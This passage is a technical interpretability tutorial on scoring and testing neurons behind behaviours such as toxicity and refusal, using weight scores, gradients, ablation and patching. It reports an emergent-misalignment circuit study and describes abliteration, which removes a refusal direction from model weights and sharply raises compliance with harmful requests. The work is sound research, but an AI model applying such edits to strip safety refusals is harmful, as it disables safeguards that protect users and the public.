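The activation contrast can find neurons that affect the behaviour indirectly, but it also finds neurons that have no effect on it. A neuron may write into dimensions that later layers barely use, or other neurons may cancel its output, and its contrast could still be as large as that of a neuron that switches on the behaviour.

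Some neurons respond to the behaviour after it has happened. If a researcher averages activations over whole responses, a neuron that fires on swear words the model has just written will have a large contrast. It can't have caused the first swear word, because the activation at a token can only affect the tokens that follow. It may still make the next one more or less likely. The researcher can check by recomputing the contrast using only the tokens before the first swear word. If the contrast disappears, the neuron probably did little to start the behaviour.

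Other neurons may respond to an instruction that the model then fails to follow. In an informal case study posted on a forum in 2026, a researcher fine-tuned a small Gemma model to take on personality traits given as numbers in the system prompt. Some sparse-autoencoder features tracked the neuroticism number closely, with correlations up to about 0.9. The researcher ranked the features by their alignment with a direction that changed how neurotic the model's answers were. The features that tracked the number had a median rank of 7,695, while features that distinguished anxious from calm text had a median rank of 70. Amplifying the features that tracked the number had little or no reliable effect.

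The gap is large, but two details make it less surprising. The researcher built the control direction from prompts high and low in the trait, much like those used to find the concept features, so some of the alignment came from the method. And in a test with 90 responses, the number in the prompt had almost no correlation with the neuroticism of the answer (−0.015). If the number had no effect, a feature that only tracked it probably wasn't driving the behaviour.

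The same case study found no such separation for refusal. Of the 32 features best aligned with a direction that controlled refusal, 13 were also among the features that best detected harmful prompts. The researcher guesses that harmful prompts feed fairly directly into refusal, while a number has to pass through several steps before it can affect personality. If so, an activation contrast should identify causes better when the path from trigger to response is short.

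## Testing the scores by intervention

When a weight score and an activation contrast give different shortlists, a researcher has to change the neurons on each list while the model runs and measure how much the behaviour changes to find out which list contains the neurons that produce it.

### Designing a fair test

The researcher should select the same number of neurons with each score and ablate or patch them all in the same way. With contrasting texts, a natural way to patch a neuron is to replace its activation on text that shows the behaviour with its average activation on text that doesn't. The test prompts should be new, since some neurons will have scored highly on the original data by chance.

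The researcher should also measure general ability, for example accuracy on unrelated questions. A fall in toxicity means little if general ability falls too, because a model that writes gibberish will also score low on toxicity.

Changing any group of neurons disturbs a model somewhat, so the test also needs random groups with the same number of neurons from each layer. Let $B(S)$ be the rate of the behaviour after intervening on the selected set $S$, and let $Q_1,\dots,Q_R$ be the random sets. The effect specific to $S$ is

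$$\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R}B(Q_r)-B(S)$$

Ideally, the random neurons should also have outputs about as large as those of the selected neurons, because most random neurons have outputs near zero on any given text. If the selected set were no better than random, it would still beat all $R$ random sets with probability $1/(R+1)$, which is 9% for ten random sets and 5% for 19. Reliably detecting a fall from 32.5% to 27.5% also takes about 1,300 independent responses per condition.

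Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, ran a similar test on attention heads. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. The fine-tuning also made the models misbehave on unrelated topics. They computed each copy's misalignment direction as a difference of means. To rank the heads, they patched each head's output from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far the residual stream at layer 23 turned towards that direction. They then replaced the top five heads' outputs in the fine-tuned model with those from the original. The table shows the share of responses that a judge model classed as misaligned.

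| Fine-tuned on | No intervention | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced (average of ten sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The selected heads beat all ten random sets in each model, and the number of coherent responses went up slightly. The results for finance and sports are convincing. The medical result is weaker, since the 95% interval for the selected heads' advantage over random heads runs from 1.7 to 20.2 percentage points. Each condition had 144 responses, but they came from only nine prompts.

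Ablating neurons tests whether they are necessary. Shilov and colleagues also test whether they are sufficient, by zeroing every other MLP neuron in the same layers. They spare only a few others, which rank among the five most important in their layer on more than 20% of prompts. For the six "an" neurons, this removed about 86,000 others, but the median KL divergence was only 0.053. KL divergence measures how far the next-token probabilities have moved, and is zero if they haven't. Removing the six along with all the others gave a divergence of 3.15. This is less than the 4.99 from removing the six alone, so the effect of an ablation depends on which other neurons are left in place.

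From this reduced model, the researchers removed every possible combination of the six neurons. Removing all six gave an average divergence of 4.56, and keeping only one, in layer 14, lowered this to 0.68. But removing only that neuron had little effect. In a different group, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. A shortlist therefore needs testing both as a group and one neuron at a time.

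### Activation times gradient

Ablating every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B separately would take 458,752 runs of the model per prompt. Gradients give a cheap approximation. If $B$ is a number that measures the behaviour, then setting a neuron's activation $m_i$ to zero changes it by roughly

$$\Delta B\approx-m_i\,\frac{\partial B}{\partial m_i}$$

One forward pass and one backward pass give this estimate for all the neurons at once. To estimate the effect of patching in another value $m_i'$, we multiply the gradient by $m_i'-m_i$ instead.

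The gradient also has a simple relation to the weight score. A neuron affects the rest of the model only through what it adds to the residual stream, so by the chain rule

$$\frac{\partial B}{\partial m_i}=v_i\cdot g,\qquad g=\frac{\partial B}{\partial h}$$

where $h$ is the stream just after the neuron's layer. The vector $g$ is the direction in which a small push to the stream would increase the behaviour fastest, taking into account everything that later layers would do with it. Activation times gradient is therefore $m_i(v_i\cdot g)$, which is the neuron's contribution along a behaviour direction, with the fixed direction $\hat b$ replaced by one that the researcher recomputes at every token. A neuron whose output weights are perpendicular to $\hat b$ can still get a high score if later layers turn its output into the behaviour.

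Using gradients requires a differentiable $B$, which rules out the toxicity rating of a whole response. The difference in log probability between a toxic and a harmless continuation would work. The component of the stream along $\hat b$ at a later layer would also work, and would include indirect effects up to that layer.

Scores computed by switching neurons off can exclude indirect effects. Kavuri and colleagues zero each neuron but pass the output of its layer straight to the unembedding, skipping the layers in between. Their score therefore measures only the direct effect on the next word.

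### Where the linear estimate fails

The estimate assumes that the gradient stays constant as the activation moves to its new value. Suppose a model chooses between an insult and a polite word, the insult leads by 6 in the final token scores, and one neuron contributes 4 of that lead. Removing the neuron lowers the log probability of the insult by 0.124, but the gradient estimate is only 0.010, because the insult's probability is already so close to 1 that a small change in the lead barely affects it. The estimate would be exact if $B$ were the lead itself, which is a good reason to use score differences where possible.

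A later neuron that is firmly off causes the same problem. Its gradient is close to zero, so it contributes almost nothing to the estimate, even if a large change in the stream would switch it on.

Integrated gradients reduce the error by averaging the gradient at several points between the original state and the patched one:

$$(m_i-m_i')\,\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\partial B}{\partial m_i}\bigg|_{j/n}$$

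Here $j/n$ is how far the point lies along the path from the patched state to the original. Using five points raises the estimate for the insult from 0.010 to 0.083, and using 30 raises it to 0.117.

In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) found that averaging the gradient over several points ranked a model's parts better than the plain gradient estimate did. Their benchmark keeps the top-ranked parts and replaces the activations of all the others with those from a different prompt. The score reflects how much of the model's preference for the right answer survives, averaged over different numbers of kept parts. A random ranking scores about 0.25. Across 12 combinations of model and task, the plain gradient estimate averaged 0.46 on the validation data. Averaging the gradient over ten points raised this to 1.30, and using 30 points brought no further gain.

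These parts were whole attention heads and MLP layers, and replacing an entire layer is a much bigger change than replacing one neuron. The linear estimate should therefore do better on neurons than it did here. Patching itself also showed a limit on the benchmark. Ranking parts by patching them one at a time, which doesn't rely on gradients, averaged about 1.15 in the better of two versions. Measuring each part's effect accurately isn't enough to find a good set if the parts can replace one another.

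Arora and colleagues' own method learns the ranking. At each training step, it picks a random number $k$, keeps roughly the top $k$ parts, replaces the rest, and adjusts the scores to preserve the model's answer. The method averaged 2.06. They also tried it on neurons, in four arithmetic tasks for which earlier work had identified the neurons responsible. On these tasks, integrated gradients were about as good at finding small sets that preserve the answer, and the learned ranking matched them only with suitable optimiser settings. Integrated gradients, which take less compute, may therefore be good enough for a shortlist of neurons.

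### Eight scores on the same prompts

The most direct comparison of activation-based and gradient-based scores for neurons is an experiment by Shilov and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B. For each of eight scores, they took the top five neurons per layer on each of a million prompts and grouped neurons that often appeared together. They then tested on new prompts whether the groups were necessary and sufficient for the model's prediction in at least one layer. The table gives the share of prompts for which one of the first 10,000 groups passed.

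| Score | Prompts covered |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient of the top prediction | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × gradient of the top prediction | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient of the actual next token | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient of the margin between the top two predictions | 8.74% |
| Gradient of the top prediction alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × length of output weights | 2.74% |
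| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |

As a baseline, the researchers shuffled neurons between the groups from the best score, keeping each neuron in its own layer. The shuffled groups covered 2.91% of prompts, slightly more than any score based on activation alone. This baseline is demanding because the shuffled groups still consist of neurons that the best score had selected, so the result doesn't show that picking neurons with large activations is worse than picking neurons at random.

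The gradient alone did more than twice as well as activation alone. The gradient equals $v_i\cdot g$, so it is in effect a weight score. The direction in which a neuron writes therefore carries a lot of information about whether the neuron matters. But the researchers recomputed $g$ for every prompt, which takes a forward and a backward pass, and a single fixed direction may do much worse.

Multiplying the activation by the length of the output weights, by contrast, made almost no difference, so knowing the size of a neuron's output helps very little without also knowing its direction. The result also suggests that the arbitrary division of a gated neuron's scale between its input and output weights isn't a serious problem when comparing neurons within one layer.

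The test somewhat favours gradient-based scores, because the best score estimates each neuron's effect on the same prediction that the ablations then disturb. It also covers only the last token of each prompt, and the groups of neurons it finds mostly handle things like set phrases, grammar and formatting. A value or a tendency towards toxic language may involve many more neurons.

Shilov and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to a weight score for a behaviour. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) had used interventions to find the subspaces of layer 18 that carry the results of additions, then selected neurons whose output weights aligned strongly with those subspaces. Shilov and colleagues checked how many of these neurons were among the top 40 in the layer by activation times gradient. They found 17 of 28 for plain addition, 20 of 26 for questions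 about hours, 13 of 16 for months and 14 of 15 for weekdays. A random list of 40 neurons from the layer would contain, on average, about 0.1 of the 28 addition neurons.

So a score based on output weights can identify nearly the same neurons as a score that includes activations and indirect effects. However, this was a favourable case because Feucht and colleagues already knew the right layer and had learned the subspaces by intervention, which makes it much more likely that the model uses them. A difference of means has neither advantage. The test also measures agreement between two scores, so we can't use it to determine which is right about the 11 addition neurons that the gradient missed.

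### Zeroing rows of the weight matrices

*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) compared seven ways of ranking "neurons" in five models, where a "neuron" is a row of a weight matrix. In a gated MLP without biases, zeroing a row of the gate weights or the linear input weights switches off exactly one neuron in the usual sense, because one factor of its activation becomes zero. Zeroing a row of the output matrix instead stops the whole layer from writing to one coordinate of the residual stream.

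One test is to remove the 30% of rows that a method ranks as least important, or the 30% it ranks as most important, and measure perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. If the ranking is good, removing the least important rows should raise perplexity only a little. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing them gave a perplexity of 98 with integrated gradients and 830 with layer-wise relevance propagation, a related method that passes credit for the output backwards through the layers. Combining the two rankings gave 66. Ranking rows by average activation gave about 140,000, and ranking them by the size of their weights times the typical size of their inputs gave about 360,000.

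Even the best of these models was badly damaged, with an average accuracy of 0.39 over eight tests where guessing gives about 0.28. But the results differed greatly between rankings. Removing the rows that average activation ranked as unimportant raised perplexity above 128,256, the value for a model that assigns equal probability to every token in Llama's vocabulary. Removing the most important rows is less informative, because every method then gave a perplexity near a million or above, and the models were too damaged to compare usefully.

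The ranking by average activation was also almost perfectly reproducible, with a rank correlation of 0.994 between rankings from 8 and 128 text samples, higher than for any of the gradient-based methods. A weight score is reproducible by construction once the direction is fixed, but this result is a good reason not to count that in its favour.

Eswar and colleagues then looked for rows that push the model towards complying with harmful requests more than with harmless ones, and zeroed them to make the model refuse. A penalty in the ranking protected rows that matter for ordinary text. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, zeroing the rows selected by relevance propagation raised the refusal rate for requests involving crime to 93%, compared with 26% for random rows from the same layers. For hateful requests, the figures were 81% and 27%. Zeroing the rows with the largest average activations instead lowered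 refusals of hateful requests from 49% to 12%.

The random rows had no protection for ordinary text, so part of their poor result may come from damage to the model. For medical requests, where the edit removed 10% of the rows, the random rows gave a refusal rate of only 0.3%, but the selected rows had also reduced the model's accuracy on school mathematics to about zero. A better comparison is a separate random ranking that the researchers tuned in the same way as the real ones. It reached refusal rates of 5% to 38% across the five types of request, so the choice of rows clearly matters. However, refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%, so the edits were less selective than they might seem.

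Both gradient-based methods increased refusals, but their lists shared few rows. The Jaccard index of their top 1% of rows was 3% to 6%, against 0.5% by chance. Two neuron scores can therefore disagree even when both their lists pass an intervention test. Eswar and colleagues claim only that their rows are sufficient to change the behaviour, not that they are necessary for it.

### How far these tests apply to weight scores

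Neither the eight-score comparison nor the row-zeroing study included a weight score that uses a behaviour direction. Shilov and colleagues included only the length of the output weights. Eswar and colleagues' weight-only ranking uses the average size of the weights in a row. For a neuron's gate or linear input weights, this measures how strongly the neuron reads from the stream, not what it writes. They list direction-based methods among their omissions, so their poor results for weight size are not evidence against scoring neurons by alignment with a behaviour direction.

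Arora and colleagues did test an edit that uses a direction and output weights together, though not to rank neurons. The edit, known as abliteration, removes from the weights whatever they write along a refusal direction $\hat b$. For a neuron, this means

$$v_i\;\rightarrow\;v_i-(v_i\cdot\hat b)\,\hat b$$

which sets its weight score to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this raised a 0–100 score for helpful answers to harmful requests from 2.6 to 68.6, while accuracy on school mathematics stayed at about 81%. What the model writes along the refusal direction therefore matters a great deal in total. Since the edit applies to every neuron and to attention as well, it can't show whether the neurons with the highest scores matter most.

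The most relevant intervention evidence still comes from three studies. Yang and colleagues patched toxic-aligned neurons, Han and colleagues amplified value neurons, and Yu and Ananiadou ablated neurons and found that those promoting the right answer mattered more if they were also active. A direct comparison of the scores is missing, though it would not need much compute. The experiment would take one behaviour in a current model, select equal numbers of neurons per layer by weight score, activation contrast, contribution contrast and gradient, and ablate each set on new prompts alongside matched random sets.

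### When interventions mislead

Interventions can also understate a neuron's importance, because later layers may compensate for its loss. Suppose a neuron adds 3 along the toxicity direction, and removing it causes previously inactive later neurons to add 2. The ablation will then show a fall of only 1. To detect this, a researcher can repeat the ablation while holding all later activations at their original values. The fall would then be 3, and the difference of 2 is the compensation.

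Holding neurons fixed can also show which ones carry an effect. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picks the larger of two numbers. Patching the part of the residual stream that encodes the numbers could switch the model's answer. When they froze 12 neurons in layers 14 and 15 at their unpatched activations, the same patch switched the answer much less often. Those neurons must therefore carry much of the comparison, which ablating each one separately might not have revealed.

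Zero can be an unnatural value for a neuron. Neuron C in the worked example always fires at about 1.5, so setting it to zero gives later layers an input that never occurs in a normal run. Any damage could come from that unusual input rather than from the loss of information. Using the neuron's average avoids the constant shift, but the average can be unnatural too. If a neuron is at 0 on nine tokens out of ten and at 10 on the other, its average is 1, a value it never takes. Replacing all the selected activations with those from a single matching text is safer, because each value, and the combination of values, has then occurred in a real run.

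Eswar and colleagues argue that unnatural states don't explain their results, because removing important rows causes the same general disruption as removing unimportant ones, and this cancels when they compare the two. The argument is only partly convincing, since effects don't necessarily add in a nonlinear model and the disruption may not cancel. Their layer-matched random sets answer the objection better, at least when the edited model still works.

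Conversely, amplifying a neuron's activations, as Han and colleagues did by a factor of seven in Qwen2.5-7B, may change the behaviour even if its normal activations are far too small to matter. Researchers could help detect this by checking whether the effect appears within the neuron's usual range, for example below its 99th percentile on ordinary text.

### Dormant pathways

Patching can also create an effect by using a pathway that the model normally leaves idle. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen when a researcher patches along a direction rather than replacing a whole component. If $a_A$ and $a_B$ are the activations on two texts and $w$ is a unit direction, patching from A into B along $w$ gives

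$$a_B+\bigl((a_A-a_B)\cdot w\bigr)\,w$$

Suppose $w$ is an equal mixture of two perpendicular directions. One is disconnected, meaning that its value differs between toxic and harmless text but has no effect on later layers. The other is dormant, meaning that its value is the same on both texts but would affect the output if it changed. Say the disconnected coordinate is 4 on toxic text and 0 on harmless text, and the dormant coordinate is 0 on both. Patching from toxic to harmless text along $w$ sets both coordinates to 2. The change in the dormant coordinate can make the model write an insult, although the dormant direction plays no part in the model's unpatched response to either text.

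MLP layers have many dimensions in which this can happen. In Llama-3.1-8B, each layer turns 14,336 activations into 4,096 outputs, so at least 10,240 dimensions of activation space have no effect on the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues studied a task in which GPT-2 has to work out which person receives an object. They found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of a name, even though the layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They think such directions are common, and consider patching in the residual stream less risky.

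Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They also attribute the practical examples to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The two groups disagree mostly about which directions should be called illusory, and neither disputes the algebra. A researcher can remove the disconnected part of $w$ and patch again. If the effect disappears, the patch may have depended on a dormant pathway and needs further checking, but Wu and colleagues' objection is a reason not to reject the direction on that basis alone.

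Replacing a single neuron's whole activation doesn't involve a mixed direction of this kind, but something similar can still happen. Suppose two neurons in the same layer both fire on toxic text, and one adds 2 along the toxicity direction while the other subtracts 2. Their contributions cancel, but patching either neuron alone changes the behaviour. Makelov and colleagues describe their result similarly, as two subspaces that cancel until a patch separates them. Patching the whole layer is a useful check. If patching one neuron has an effect but patching the whole layer doesn't, other neurons in the layer are probably cancelling that neuron's contribution.

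### An order for the checks

Since the weight score is so cheap, it makes sense to start there and leave the expensive tests for a short list.

A weight-based screen scores every neuron by the absolute value of $v_i\cdot\hat b$ and keeps a generous share of each layer, perhaps the top 5%. The same procedure is then repeated with directions built from shuffled labels. The screen has failed if the top real scores are no higher than the shuffled ones, or if a second direction built from different prompts gives a very different list. In the worked example, a cut-off of 0.4 would keep neurons A, B, C, E and F and drop D.

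The **contribution contrast** filter ranks the remaining neurons by $\Delta_i(v_i\cdot\hat b)$, using activations recorded on texts that were not used to build the direction. This removes B, which never fires, and C, which fires equally on all text. (If the aim is to weaken the behaviour rather than to explain the contrast, neurons like C are worth keeping for the ablation.) If a neuron's contribution changes sign or nearly vanishes on the new texts, the original contrast probably came from chance or from something else in the data, such as punctuation. If the neurons that pass account for only a small part of the total contrast along the direction, the behaviour probably depends on attention or on many small contributions.

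A gradient check scores all the neurons by activation times gradient, including those the screen dropped, because the backward pass covers them anyway. If a neuron has a large contribution but a gradient score near zero, later layers may ignore its output, or the model's output probability may be too close to 0 or 1 for the linear estimate to work. Integrated gradients can help distinguish these cases. If the contribution and the gradient score have opposite signs, later layers probably reverse the neuron's direct effect. If neurons like D now rank near the top, the screen has missed indirect effects, and those neurons should go back on the list.

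Ablation can confirm the final list of neurons. The test patches them as a group on new prompts, then removes them one at a time and in small combinations. The comparison needs at least 19 random sets that match the list by layer and, if possible, by output size. The list has failed if it does no better than the random sets, or if general ability falls along with the behaviour. If the group has a clear effect but no single neuron does, the neurons are probably redundant. If the group has much less effect than the gradient scores predicted, repeating the test with later layers frozen will show whether those layers are compensating.
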